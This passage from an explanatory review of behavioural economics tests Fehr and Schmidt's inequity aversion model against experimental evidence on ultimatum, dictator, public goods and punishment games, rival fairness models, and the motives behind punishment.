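| 10 percent | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 |

Without punishment, this mixture produces almost no cooperation. In a typical experiment, with four players and a return of 0.5, one player with a beta below 0.5 is enough to stop everyone from contributing. The chance that all four have a beta of 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. This prediction fits the 73 percent of participants who gave nothing in the last round reasonably well, but leaves the other 27 percent largely unexplained. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that random errors might explain many of them.

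With punishment, a return of 0.4 and a punishment cost of 0.2, a group of four can sustain full cooperation if at least one member has an alpha of 4 or at least two have an alpha of 1. It cannot if all four have an alpha of 0.5 or less (13.0 percent of groups), or if exactly one has an alpha of 1 and the rest have less (25.9 percent). The remaining 61.1 percent of randomly drawn groups can cooperate fully. Fehr and Schmidt call this roughly consistent with Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, where about 80 percent of players cooperated fully.

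The figure depends on these people having a beta of exactly 0.6, the lowest value at which an enforcer is willing to contribute when the return is 0.4. The ultimatum offers show only that their beta is above 0.5.

The result also assumes that people know whether their group has enforcers. A selfish player who knows only the mix of player types in the population would see a 46 percent chance that the other three include enough enforcers. If he contributes nothing while they contribute everything, he can expect to earn about 33, slightly more than the 32 he gets by contributing. In fixed groups, people can learn over several rounds who punishes. Members of Fehr and Gächter's constantly changing groups couldn't do this, and their contributions rose much less. Sousa (2010) found that a system of sanctions did not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free riders often escaped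 it.

Group size matters more than Fehr and Schmidt expected. They guessed that a moderate increase would make little difference because larger groups are more likely to include someone very envious. But however envious a lone enforcer is, she punishes only if c is below 1/(n − 1). In a larger group, the free rider is a smaller part of her comparison, and punishing puts her behind more contributors who don't punish. When c is 0.2, no one can enforce cooperation alone in a group of six or more. A group of six needs either three members with an alpha of 4 or five with a beta of 0.6, and only about 5 percent of randomly drawn groups have them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some other groups might cooperate too.

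The mixture fits the prisoner's dilemma less well. Hashidate reports a 2016 experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1 while raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent. The model correctly predicts the direction of this change, since the beta needed for mutual cooperation falls from 0.67 to 0.17. But even at a reward of 6, players with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6 would cooperate only if they expected at least 73 percent of others to do so, and the other types who might cooperate would have to expect more. Only 70 percent of the assumed population would cooperate under any belief, so the model predicts that nobody cooperates.

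### Many possible outcomes

A group with enforcers may still fail to cooperate. Full contribution is an equilibrium, but so is any lower common contribution. If everyone gives 5 tokens, enforcers punish only those who give less than 5, and nobody gains by giving more. If everyone gives nothing, nobody is ahead and enforcers have no one to punish. The utility function does not determine which of these outcomes a group reaches.

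Fehr and Schmidt argue that people will settle on full contribution because it is the only outcome that both treats everyone equally and maximizes the group's earnings. This would make it a focal point, an outcome people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an idea about what people notice that is not part of the model. It fits Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups much better than their changing groups, which never settled on a common contribution level.

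Groups whose members can talk should agree on an outcome more easily. Alsobay and colleagues found that whether players could chat was the best predictor of how punishment affected a group's earnings. The return on contributions and the price of punishment, which matter most in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, were not among the six most important predictors.

Their experiment also shows that real groups fall short of Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, in which the threat of punishment is enough and nobody has to carry it out. In a second wave, with 20 new versions of the game and 8 to 12 repetitions of each, punishment raised contributions from 74 to 82 percent of the endowment. Earnings would have risen too if nobody had needed to punish. But people did pay to punish, and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 means full cooperation, though this drop narrowly misses the usual threshold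 for statistical significance.

The focal point disappears when members benefit unequally from the shared project. If everyone contributes fully, those who value the project more end up richer, so the outcome that earns the group the most is no longer equal. Fehr and Schmidt predict that cooperation becomes impossible if the difference is large enough, even with punishment. Reuben and Riedl, in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, studied groups in which some members gain from contributing regardless of what the others do. Punishment was less effective at raising everyone's contributions in these groups than in ordinary ones, and members aimed it less at the worst free riders.

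## Do people's choices fit the model?

Fehr and Schmidt tested their model by comparing the share of people who rejected low offers in one set of experiments with the share who contributed or free rode in another set, which involved different people. A model can predict these shares correctly and still be wrong about individuals, if the people who act fairly in one game are not the ones who act fairly in the next. Fehr and Schmidt called their comparison "rather crude" and proposed a stricter test, in which the same people play several games and each person's alpha and beta, estimated from one game, are used to predict their choices in the others.

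### Why dictators give less than half

The linear formula does not fit even the overall distribution of gifts in the dictator game, where it predicts that each dictator gives either half or nothing. With the mix of betas that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 40 percent of dictators would give half and 60 percent would give nothing, but most dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave something in between. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel in which 64 percent of dictators gave something.

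Fehr and Schmidt's fix is to make guilt grow faster as the gap widens. For example, a dictator who gives away a share s of the sum could suffer a penalty of b × (1 − 2s)², where 1 − 2s is the gap and b is a constant. Each cent she gives away then relieves less guilt than the one before, so she stops when the gap has shrunk to 1/(4b) of the sum. She gives 25 percent if b is 0.5, 37.5 percent if it is 1, and nothing if it is 0.25 or less.

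A purely squared penalty has the opposite fault. It predicts that no dictator gives exactly half, because the guilt over a tiny gap is too small to justify giving up another cent. Yet 20 to 40 percent of dictators in the two experiments from the 1990s did give half. To fit both equal splits and smaller gifts, the guilt term needs a linear part and a curved part, which adds one parameter per person.

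### The same people in four games

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports the kind of test that Fehr and Schmidt had asked for. In it, 72 students at Royal Holloway, none of them economists, played four two-person games once each. They learned nothing about other people's choices until the end, when the researchers picked one game at random and paid them for it. Eleven students made choices that did not yield unique values for both alpha and beta, which left 61.

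The researchers calculated each student's alpha from the smallest share of £20 she would accept in an ultimatum game. An ordinary dictator game shows only whether beta is above or below 0.5, so they measured beta with 21 choices. In each, the student could keep £20 and leave the other person nothing, or take an equal split, which ranged from nothing each to £20 each. Someone who keeps the £20 when the split is £8 each but gives it up for £9 each is indifferent at about £8.50, so her beta is 1 − 8.5/20, or about 0.58.

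The alphas were distributed almost exactly as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed in 1999. The betas were higher than they had assumed, with 56 percent of students at 0.5 or above rather than the assumed 40 percent. The students' alphas and betas were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), whereas the 1999 calculation had assumed a perfect correlation. For 23 of the 61 students, beta was larger than alpha, which the model rules out.

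The researchers then used these numbers to predict the other decisions. In the public good game, the return on contributions was 0.7, so anyone with a beta below 0.3 should have given nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first and the payoffs were T = 17, R = 14, P = 10 and S = 7, so a second mover should have returned cooperation only with a beta of at least 0.3.

| Decision | Who should make it | Number predicted | Number who did | Among those predicted | Among the rest |
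|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | beta above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | beta below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | alpha below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect on a cooperator as second mover | beta below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

In the first three rows, the number of people predicted to make a choice is statistically indistinguishable from the number who made it, but the last two columns show that the model mostly picked out the wrong people. Two-thirds of the students predicted to contribute nothing contributed something, and first movers cooperated equally often whether their alpha was high or low. Beta helped to predict who would do what only in the last row, where the model's predicted total was badly wrong.

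Some of the "rest" could have made the same choices without contradicting the model. A student with a low beta may offer half if she fears rejection, and one with a high beta may contribute nothing if she expects her partner to do the same. The first movers' threshold also assumes that they knew how common guilt was among the others. But the 15 students with a beta above 0.5 who offered less than half, and the 13 with a beta below 0.3 who contributed, do contradict the model.

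Random error would also weaken the link between games, since each student made most decisions only once. It can't be the whole explanation, because the students' choices were related in other ways. Those who returned cooperation as second movers also offered more in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.49) and contributed more to the public good (0.41). Nine students were cooperative in all four of the decisions in the table, and eleven were cooperative in none. Students who cooperated as first movers also tended to cooperate as second movers. Inequity aversion does not predict this, but it would happen if people expected others to behave as they do.

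Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula fits group behavior because it roughly stands in for a different motive in each game, and that a person with one of these motives need not have the others. Fehr and Schmidt's view that alpha and beta partly reflect reactions to other people's intentions explains some of the failures. A dictator is not reacting to anyone's intentions, so her beta may be a poor predictor of how she treats a partner who has just cooperated. The same view does not explain why alpha predicted neither contributions nor first moves, since alpha was measured from responses to another player's offers.

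### What the estimates add up to

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of alpha and beta from 40 articles, giving more weight to the more precise estimates and accounting for correlation between those from the same study. They put the average alpha at 0.47 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.64) and the average beta at 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40). Fehr and Schmidt had assumed averages of 0.85 and 0.32, so their average for guilt (beta) was close, but their average for envy (alpha) was too high.

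The averages for alpha (envy) and beta (guilt) are both clearly above zero, but the difference between them is not statistically significant. In 83 of the 140 cases where researchers estimated both numbers, alpha was no larger than beta. About 40 percent of the alphas were zero or negative, meaning these people did not mind being behind or even liked others to have more. A correction for selective publication reverses the order, with alpha at 0.34 and beta at 0.40, although Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such selection.

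Alpha (envy) and beta (guilt) vary greatly with the type of task. In games where each player can affect the other's earnings, their estimates imply an average alpha of 0.83 and an average beta of 0.23. When one person simply chooses how to divide money, alpha falls to 0.24 and beta rises to 0.37. Envy therefore outweighs guilt, as the model assumes, in the bargaining and cooperation games that Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain, but not when the other person cannot respond. This is awkward for the model, which treats alpha and beta as traits of the person rather than of the task.

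The averages are also of little use for predicting what a group will do. Someone with the average alpha of 0.47 and the average beta of 0.33 would reject offers below 24 percent, give nothing as a dictator and contribute nothing to a project with a return of 0.4. Fehr and Schmidt's account of cooperation depends on the minority whose alpha and beta are both far above average. The averages can't settle whether guilt is curved either, because only two of the 144 estimates of beta come from a formula that allows it.

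None of this supports the self-interest model. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) review laboratory and field evidence and find that purely selfish people are a minority.

### Did Fehr and Schmidt choose the numbers to fit?

The economist Avner Shaked began a long dispute over the model with a pamphlet dated 1 March 2005, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*. In a reply dated the next day, Fehr and Schmidt accused him of misquoting and misinterpreting them. In *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006), Shaked argued that the theory has infinitely many parameters and so can predict almost anything from selfish competition to full cooperation, depending on their values. If so, the theory explains an experiment's results only when the parameter values are set independently of that experiment.

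Shaked and the game theorist Ken Binmore then used the model as their case study in *Experimental economics* (2010), a critique of the whole field. They charged that Fehr and Schmidt made claims their data did not support. Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On inequity aversion* (2010) that the criticism "is not substantiated". In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) called the critique "deeply flawed" and defended the wider evidence that people care about others' payoffs. Binmore and Shaked pointed out in a rejoinder that neither reply had disputed their statements of fact.

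Both defenders and critics of the model can draw on the 1999 paper. In the model's favour, Fehr and Schmidt applied alpha and beta values from one game to others, and their result for competing proposers holds whatever the values of alpha and beta. With the same mix of types, the model also came close to the average offers in Fischbacher and colleagues' later market experiments, once it allowed for mistakes.

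The criticism is much stronger against the calculation that 61.1 percent of groups could cooperate fully when punishment is possible. That figure depends on a beta of 0.6, which the ultimatum offers do not establish. At a beta of 0.55, no group would meet the condition for cooperation. The figure also depends on the assumed correlation between alpha and beta. If the two were unrelated, as they were among the Royal Holloway students, and everything else stayed the same, fewer than a quarter of groups would meet the condition.

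The offers may not reveal beta because, as Blanco and colleagues point out, a proposer's offer depends on what she thinks responders will reject. In their experiment, responders rejected so many low offers that even a selfish proposer who knew this should have offered half. Proposers would then all have made the same offer whatever their beta, and a researcher could have learned nothing about guilt from it.

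### Two rival formulas

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a similar model at about the same time and published it in 2000. A player in their model cares about her own payoff and her share of the group's total. For a given payoff, she is happiest when that share is exactly 1/n. She compares herself with the group average and does not care how the rest is divided among the others.

Fehr and Schmidt object that such a player cannot tell whom to punish. In their group of four, with a free rider on 44 tokens and three contributors on 24, each contributor has 20.7 percent of the total, less than her fair quarter. If she pays 2 tokens to take 10 from someone, her share rises to 21.2 percent. The rise is the same whether she punishes the free rider or another contributor, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, punishing the free rider raises the utility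 of a contributor with an alpha of 4 and a beta of 0.6 from −2.67 to 0.67, while punishing a fellow contributor lowers it to −11.6.

As with a purely squared guilt term, dictators in Bolton and Ockenfels's model never give exactly half, because very small departures from equality barely lower their utility. The model can explain gifts of less than half, though.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's basic model, from 2002, drops the dislike of inequality altogether. A player cares about her own payoff, the total for the group and the payoff of whoever has least:

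U = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff].

Lambda (λ) is the weight a person puts on the group, and delta (δ) divides that weight between the lowest payoff and the total. Economists call concern for the lowest payoff a maximin preference. Since this formula is linear too, a dictator who follows it gives either half or nothing.

Each model can explain why someone takes money from the rich to help the poor, so most experiments cannot tell the models apart. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, designed choices that can. They asked 586 students in introductory economics courses at Humboldt University in Berlin to pick one of three ways of dividing money among three people. Each student decided once, as the person whose payoff was usually the same in all three options.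 The amounts were in German marks, worth about half a dollar each. About 30 students faced each of the choices below.

| Chooser's payoff | Others' payoffs in A | In B | In C | Fehr and Schmidt predict | Bolton and Ockenfels predict | Charness and Rabin predict | Percent choosing A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (middle) | 16 and 5 | 13 and 3 | 10 and 1 | C | B | A | 70, 27, 3 |
| 12 (richest) | 11 and 2 | 8 and 3 | 5 and 4 | A | A | A or C | 27, 20, 53 |
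| 4 (poorest) | 14 and 5 | 11 and 6 | 8 and 7 | C | C | A | 60, 7, 33 |

In the top row, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that the chooser will take money from the poorest person in order to take more from the richest, because she minds being behind more than being ahead. One student in thirty did this. In another version, option C paid the chooser 9 marks and option A paid 7, so even a selfish person should have picked C, but 77 percent chose A and 10 percent chose C.

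The richest chooser is further ahead of the other two on average if she makes them more equal, so both inequity models predict that she will leave the poorest person with 2 marks. Most choosers in this position did not. Letting guilt grow faster than the gap does not correct the prediction, since even a penalty that grew with the cube of the gap would lead her to choose B.

Engelmann and Strobel also compared Fehr and Schmidt's model with Bolton and Ockenfels's. A chooser with 10 marks could leave two others with 17 and 9, 18 and 5, or 19 and 1. The last option gave her a third of the total, which Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts she would prefer, but only 2 of 30 people chose it. Twenty-six chose the first, as Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts. The first option also had the largest total and was best for the poorest person. In a similar choice, the option predicted by Bolton and Ockenfels's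 model had the largest total, and the options predicted by the two models received 12 and 13 of the 30 choices.

When the researchers analysed all the choices together, the total payoff and the lowest payoff both mattered, but envy and guilt had no significant additional effect. When they left out the lowest payoff, inequality became highly significant. They infer that Fehr and Schmidt's formula did well where it happened to agree with concern for the poorest. The decision sheets printed the total under each option, which may have encouraged concern for it.

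Fehr and Schmidt, with Michael Naef, replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005). They argue that economics students learn early that a larger total is desirable. They repeated two of the choices in Munich and Zurich, including the one in which the chooser is poorest. Among 167 students of economics and business, 56 percent chose the largest total and 29 percent the most equal option. Among 281 students of other subjects and bank employees without a degree, 29 percent chose the largest total and 53 percent the most equal option. Political views made no difference, and women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose equality.

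This is good evidence that Engelmann and Strobel's sample exaggerated the concern for totals. Fehr and colleagues also show that the original statistical analysis is fragile. The chooser's payoff, the total, envy and guilt are so closely related that the analysis must leave one out, and the results for the others depend on which one is omitted. But Fehr and colleagues did not repeat the choice in which the chooser is richest. They accept that inequity aversion fits the choices in the top row of the table only if the penalties are curved and beta can exceed alpha, which abandons two of the model's original assumptions.

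Charness and Rabin's basic model also has a gap: it can't explain why people reject low offers or punish free riders, the choices that Fehr and Schmidt's model explains best. A responder who rejects 20 percent of the sum reduces her own payoff, the lowest payoff and the total to zero. A contributor who pays 5 tokens to take 25 from a free rider lowers her own payoff from 24 to 19, the lowest payoff by the same amount, and the total from 116 to 86. The basic formula predicts neither choice, whatever its weights, so Charness and Rabin's full model adds a term for misbehaviour.

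## Do people punish inequality or bad conduct?

A contributor who pays to punish a free rider may be angry about what he did, or she may mind that he is richer. Punishment in an ordinary public good game is consistent with both motives, because whoever gives least always ends up richest. Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on earnings, but it would predict punishment in this game fairly well even if people cared only about conduct. The two motives lead to different behaviour towards someone who became rich without exploiting anyone, such as the central agent with four cooperating neighbours in the network example.

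### Punishment that leaves the gap unchanged

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, even a very envious player would not spend one token to take one from a free rider, because the gap between them would stay the same. A player who simply wants to hurt the free rider might do it anyway.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, had 213 students in Zurich play a three-person prisoner's dilemma once and then let them punish each other. Three cooperators earn 36 tokens each and three defectors earn 20 each. A lone defector earns 44, and the two cooperators earn 24 each. For 120 of the students, a token spent on punishment took 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3.33 from a cooperator. For the other 93, it took one token from either. The students stated in advance whom they would punish in each possible case.

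| Who punished whom | Punishment changes the gap | Punishment leaves the gap unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who punished defectors | 68.5 percent | 59.6 percent |
| Cooperators who punished cooperators | 6.8 percent | 0 |
| Defectors who punished defectors | 40.4 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Defectors who punished cooperators | 34.0 percent | 0 |

The formula predicts zeros throughout the last column. This is right for everyone except the cooperators who punish defectors, and their punishment sustains cooperation. The share of cooperators who punished defectors fell by 9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 73 and 47 cooperators. Those who punished took almost as much from defectors (8.0 tokens instead of 8.3), so they paid about 2.5 times as much to do it. Falk and colleagues conclude that cooperators mainly want to retaliate. Alpha cannot stand in for resentment here,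 contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's argument, because a resentful person will pay this price and an envious one will not.

The same experiment tested Bolton and Ockenfels's rival formula. A player who looks only at her own share of the total should have punished cooperators, because taking tokens from them was cheaper than taking them from defectors. Of the 73 cooperators who faced these prices, 45 punished only defectors, 5 punished both, and none punished only cooperators.

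Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007), in *Egalitarian motives in humans*, object that people may care about inequality in the whole group, which punishment can reduce even when each token spent removes only one from the target. They are right about some cases. Suppose two cooperators have 24 tokens each and a defector has 44. If one cooperator spends 8 tokens punishing the defector, the three are left with 16, 24 and 36. She is still 20 behind the defector, but the other cooperator is now only 12 behind him, and the standard deviation falls from 9.4 to 8.2. Fehr and Schmidt's model still can't explain her choice, because its players ignore gaps between other people. Concern for group inequality, in turn, can't explain why a lone cooperator with 12 tokens would punish two defectors with 32 each, since anything she spends makes the group more unequal. The published percentages do not separate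 these two cases.

Masclet and Villeval (2006), in *Punishment, Inequality and Emotions*, made a similar comparison in a public good game and also found that negative emotions were the main motive for punishment. But some participants stopped punishing when it could not reduce inequality, and people punished more heavily when inequality was larger.

### Why do some people punish cooperators?

The defectors in the table behaved very differently from the cooperators. A third of them punished cooperators when this widened their lead, and none did when it left the lead unchanged. Falk and colleagues call this a form of spite, the desire to be further ahead. Economists use the term "antisocial punishment" for punishing people who cooperated.

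The inequity aversion formula predicts some antisocial punishment, and Thöni (2014), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, derived conditions under which it occurs. It can occur in the earlier group of four, with one enforcer whose alpha is 4 and a punishment cost of 0.2. Once the enforcer has taken 25 tokens from the free rider, she has 19 tokens and the two contributors who did not punish have 24 each. Because she also dislikes being behind them, her best choice is to take 30 tokens from the free rider and 10 from each of the contributors, which costs her 10 and leaves all four with 14. Her utility is then 14, compared with 5.67 if she punishes only the free rider. The free rider would still have done better by contributing, so her threat still deters free riding, but carrying it out would mean also punishing people who contributed everything.

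Thöni then compared the predictions with data from three public good experiments. Most of the antisocial punishment did not fit the model, and he concluded that the desire to equalise payoffs is not a major cause of this punishment.

The defectors' behaviour in Zurich doesn't fit the model either. A lone defector with 44 tokens lost 11.4 on average to the two cooperators' punishment, which left him well ahead of them. A defector whose beta is zero or more would therefore not punish the cooperators. Someone who enjoys being ahead could have a negative beta, but at these prices it would have to be below −1.5 for a defector to punish two cooperators. That is a strong taste to attribute to the third of defectors who punished.

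Revenge is another possible cause of antisocial punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had teams of three make joint decisions and analysed what the members wrote to each other. Teams mostly punished out of emotion at others' low contributions, and punished back out of emotion at being punished. Since cooperators do most of the punishing, they are likely to suffer much of the revenge. This would explain antisocial punishment in repeated games, but not in the Zurich experiment, where the students played once.

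### When nobody has done anything wrong

Dawes and colleagues removed conduct as a reason to punish by having a computer assign incomes at random. In each of five rounds, 120 students at the University of California, Davis received incomes drawn from the earnings in a public good experiment by Fehr and Gächter. The students were in groups of four that changed every round, and they saw one another's incomes. Each token they spent could lower or raise another member's income by three tokens.

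Although nobody had contributed or refused to contribute anything, 68 percent of the students cut another person's income at least once, and 74 percent raised another person's income at least once. Of the tokens spent on cuts, 71 percent went to people with above-average incomes. Students who were at least ten tokens above the others' average lost more than five times as much as those at least ten below. The cuts did not decline over the five rounds.

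Many students said they would resent a higher income even when it came from luck. The researchers asked them to imagine receiving 23 tokens and then meeting a group member who had received 37. Three-quarters said they would be at least somewhat annoyed, and 52 percent said they would feel some anger. Students who reported either emotion spent 26 percent more on cutting high incomes than those who reported neither. Blount similarly found that some people reject unequal offers even when a random device generates them.

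Dawes and colleagues see their result as support for models like Fehr and Schmidt's, in which it matters whose income changes. The formula correctly predicts whose income gets cut, but not who pays for the cuts. If the poorest member of a group of four spends one token to take three from the richest, her utility falls by 1 + α for the token and rises by α because the others' average income falls by one, so she ends up worse off by one token however envious she is. The richest member would not cut anyone's income either, so the formula predicts that the cuts come from the middle of the group. The second-richest member, for example, would cut the richest one's income if her α and β add up to more than 1.5. In the experiment, the poorest member spent 96 percent more on cuts than the richest. A poor student who expected gifts to lift her above someone else might have had a reason to pay, but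 this seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The formula predicts gifts better. It predicts that the richest member will pay to raise others' incomes if her beta is above 0.5, and the richest members did spend 77 percent more on gifts than the poorest.

People may also use an option simply because the experimenter has provided it. Dawes and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by offering gifts as well as cuts. Even so, some of the activity had nothing to do with equality. Students with below-average incomes cut the incomes of others below the average 12.2 percent of the time, and sent gifts to people above it 16.9 percent of the time. In *Egalitarian Punishment in Humans*, Fowler, Johnson and colleagues report a version with 100 students that allowed only cuts. Of these students, 62 percent cut an income at least once, and the top earner in each group received 44 percent of the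 cuts.

The evidence is less clear when another person causes the inequality. In *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017), participants recruited online played a game in which a supposed second player altered their wealth. They did not reliably punish that player for creating inequality unless he had also imposed a cost on someone, in which case inequality had some effect on how they punished. This fits poorly with the idea that people pay to remove inequality whatever its origin, though participants who doubted that the other player existed may have had little wish to punish him.

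An experiment by Raihani and McAuliffe, described in Kwon's *Heterogeneity in Distributional Preferences* (2023), suggests that people punish inequality. It kept the bad conduct the same and varied the resulting payoffs. When both players started with equal amounts and one cheated the other, about half of the victims paid to punish. When the cheat started out poorer and the cheating made the two equal, victims rarely punished. But Kwon notes that people may not regard cheating as unkind when it corrects an earlier inequality, so the victims may still have been judging conduct.

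### When the richest player is not the free rider

In *Inequality Reduces Punishment-Induced Cooperation in Humans*, Fowler and colleagues added a lottery to the public good game. 100 students at Davis played five rounds in changing groups of four, with the usual 20 tokens and return of 0.4. After everyone had contributed, a computer added a random payment to each player's earnings, so a full contributor could be the richest member and a free rider the poorest. Everyone saw the contributions and earnings before punishing.

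Players punished both low contributors and high earners. For each token a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the group spent 0.41 tokens more on punishing him. It spent another 1.34 tokens on punishing the top earner, whatever he had contributed. Contributions averaged 7.4 tokens. By these estimates, if the others gave that average, the group would spend about 3 tokens punishing a player for giving nothing, more than twice what it would spend punishing him for being the richest.

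The lottery also seems to have weakened the effect of punishment. Players who had been punished raised their next contribution by 0.62 tokens, compared with 1.47 in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, which had no lottery. Contributions in the last round were less than half as high as in that experiment. Fowler and colleagues suggest that players could not tell whether others were punishing them for giving too little or for being lucky. That is plausible, but they had no control group of their own and compared their students with participants in a different experiment elsewhere, so the lottery may not account for the whole difference.

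The two motives may also go together in the same person. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *The role of egalitarian motives in altruistic punishment*, had the same students play the take-only game and the public good game with a lottery. They measured how strongly each student's cuts rose with the target's income in the first game, and how strongly the student's punishment rose as the target's contribution fell in the second. A one-unit increase in the first measure went with a half-unit increase in the second (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.97). The results for the take-only game match those from the 100 students above to the decimal, so these papers have fewer independent participants than the number of papers suggests.

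Johnson and colleagues present the link as support for Fehr and Schmidt's model, but it is significant only when they compare a target's income with the group's average. It is not significant when they compare it with the punisher's own income, as the model's formula does. They take this as evidence against spite, but it is equally a problem for the idea that self-centred envy drives punishment.

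Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, approached the question by reducing inequality before anyone could punish. Their 320 participants in Nice played a public good game once, in groups of four. In half the groups every member started with 240 units, and in the others the four members started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. In half the groups of each kind, a tax then took the same proportion of everyone's earnings and shared the proceeds equally. Finally, players could pay one unit to deduct three from someone else. If people punish free riders to reduce inequality, they should punish less after the tax.

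Total punishment of below-average contributors was about the same in all four conditions. A questionnaire measure of inequality aversion, taken beforehand, did not predict who punished. The researchers had registered both tests in advance, but their sample was too small to detect weak effects. The tax may also have been too mild. The paper gives its rate as 1.3, but this is probably a misprint for one third, because a rate of 1.3 would turn the richest member into the poorest. A tax of one third would have left two-thirds of every gap in place.

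An unplanned analysis found that the tax affected whom people punished. When starting amounts were unequal and there was no tax, low contributors received 3.1 more units of punishment for every 100 units they had earned. With the tax, the figure was 0.7, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much the targets had contributed. Because the analysis was unplanned, it is weaker evidence than the null result, but it is consistent with the Davis experiments, in which people punished the rich more heavily when luck had made incomes very unequal.

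### How far do people differ?

Averages can hide a mixture of people with different motives. Kwon classified punishers individually in a public good experiment with 136 students at Waseda University in Tokyo. They played ten rounds in changing groups of four, with a return of 0.5. After players contributed, the experiment added a random amount between −8 and 8 tokens to each player's earnings. Players saw everyone's contributions and earnings, and could spend up to three tokens punishing each of the others, with each token reducing the target's earnings by three. Kwon then used each person's 30 decisions to estimate whether their punishment depended on the target's contribution or earnings.

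| Type | Share of students | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Never punished | 38 percent | 4.2 |
| Punished low contributions | 29 percent | 9.2 |
| Punished high earnings | 26 percent | 6.2 |
| Punished without a clear pattern | 7 percent | 7.3 |

Kwon has probably put some people in the wrong group, because thirty decisions are not many and contributions and earnings were still somewhat correlated. She checked the groups with another game that reused the contributions from three earlier rounds but told players that a computer had chosen them. The share who punished nobody rose from 15 to 63 percent among those who had punished low contributions, but only from 34 to 46 percent among those who had punished high earnings, and the smaller rise could be chance.

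Students who punished low contributions also reacted to earnings, though each extra token of earnings affected their punishment about a third as much as each missing token of contribution. Those who punished high earnings did not react to contributions. Many students also misjudged what had guided them. When Kwon asked them afterwards, 27.5 percent of those who had punished low contributions named earnings, and 37.1 percent of those who had punished high earnings named contributions.

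Some of what looks like antisocial punishment may come from people who punish high earnings. When luck makes a cooperator the richest member of a group, these people will punish her, and she may conclude that cooperation does not pay. But Kwon found only ten students (7.4 percent) who seemed to punish people both for giving little and for giving much, and cooperators in the Zurich experiment also seldom punished other cooperators. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), however, concluded in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same* that the same people do both kinds of punishing.

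In Kwon's results, two-fifths of punishers based their punishment on earnings, but Falk and colleagues found that cooperators in Zurich punished almost as often when they could not narrow the payoff gap. The contributions in Kwon's table suggest an explanation. The students who punished low contributions were the most cooperative, and those who punished high earnings contributed a third less, so the Zurich cooperators may have come mostly from the first group. If so, conduct drives most of the punishment that supports cooperation. Payoff gaps drive a smaller part of it and most of the punishment of people who are merely lucky. Fehr and Schmidt's enforcer, who contributes fully and punishes only because she is behind, would then be less common than their model needs.

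## What changes when the same players meet again and again?

Fehr and Schmidt built their model for a single encounter. When an experiment lasted several rounds, they used only the last one if they had the data, partly because players who will meet again may cooperate to benefit in later rounds, whatever they think about fairness.

Because of this choice, the model predicts where play settles but not how it changes along the way, which Fehr and Schmidt call an obvious limitation. For example, it cannot explain why contributions to a public good decline over the rounds. Fehr and Schmidt also noticed that early rounds tend to be fairer than the selfish outcome, even in markets where play eventually reaches it.

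Agents on a network play the same neighbours round after round, which gives them a new reason to cooperate. A model of repeated play must also specify whether players compare their earnings from the last round or their total earnings so far, a choice that doesn't arise in the one-shot formula.

### Patience can replace guilt

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the game continues after each round with probability δ (delta), the discount factor. δ can also represent patience, meaning how much a point earned next round is worth today. In this example, both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever.

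A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. If she defects on a cooperator and compares earnings round by round, she gets 5 − 5β now and 1 in each later round. The current round carries a weight of 1 − δ and all later rounds together carry a weight of δ, so she cooperates if

3 ≥ (1 − δ)(5 − 5β) + δ, or δ ≥ (2 − 5β)/(4 − 5β).

A selfish player needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 to sustain cooperation. With a beta of 0.2 she needs only one third, and with a beta of 0.4 she can cooperate even when δ is zero, because guilt alone is enough, as in the one-shot game. Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, therefore describe fairness as a substitute for patience. They also show that players can sustain cooperation under more conditions if they know each other's preferences.

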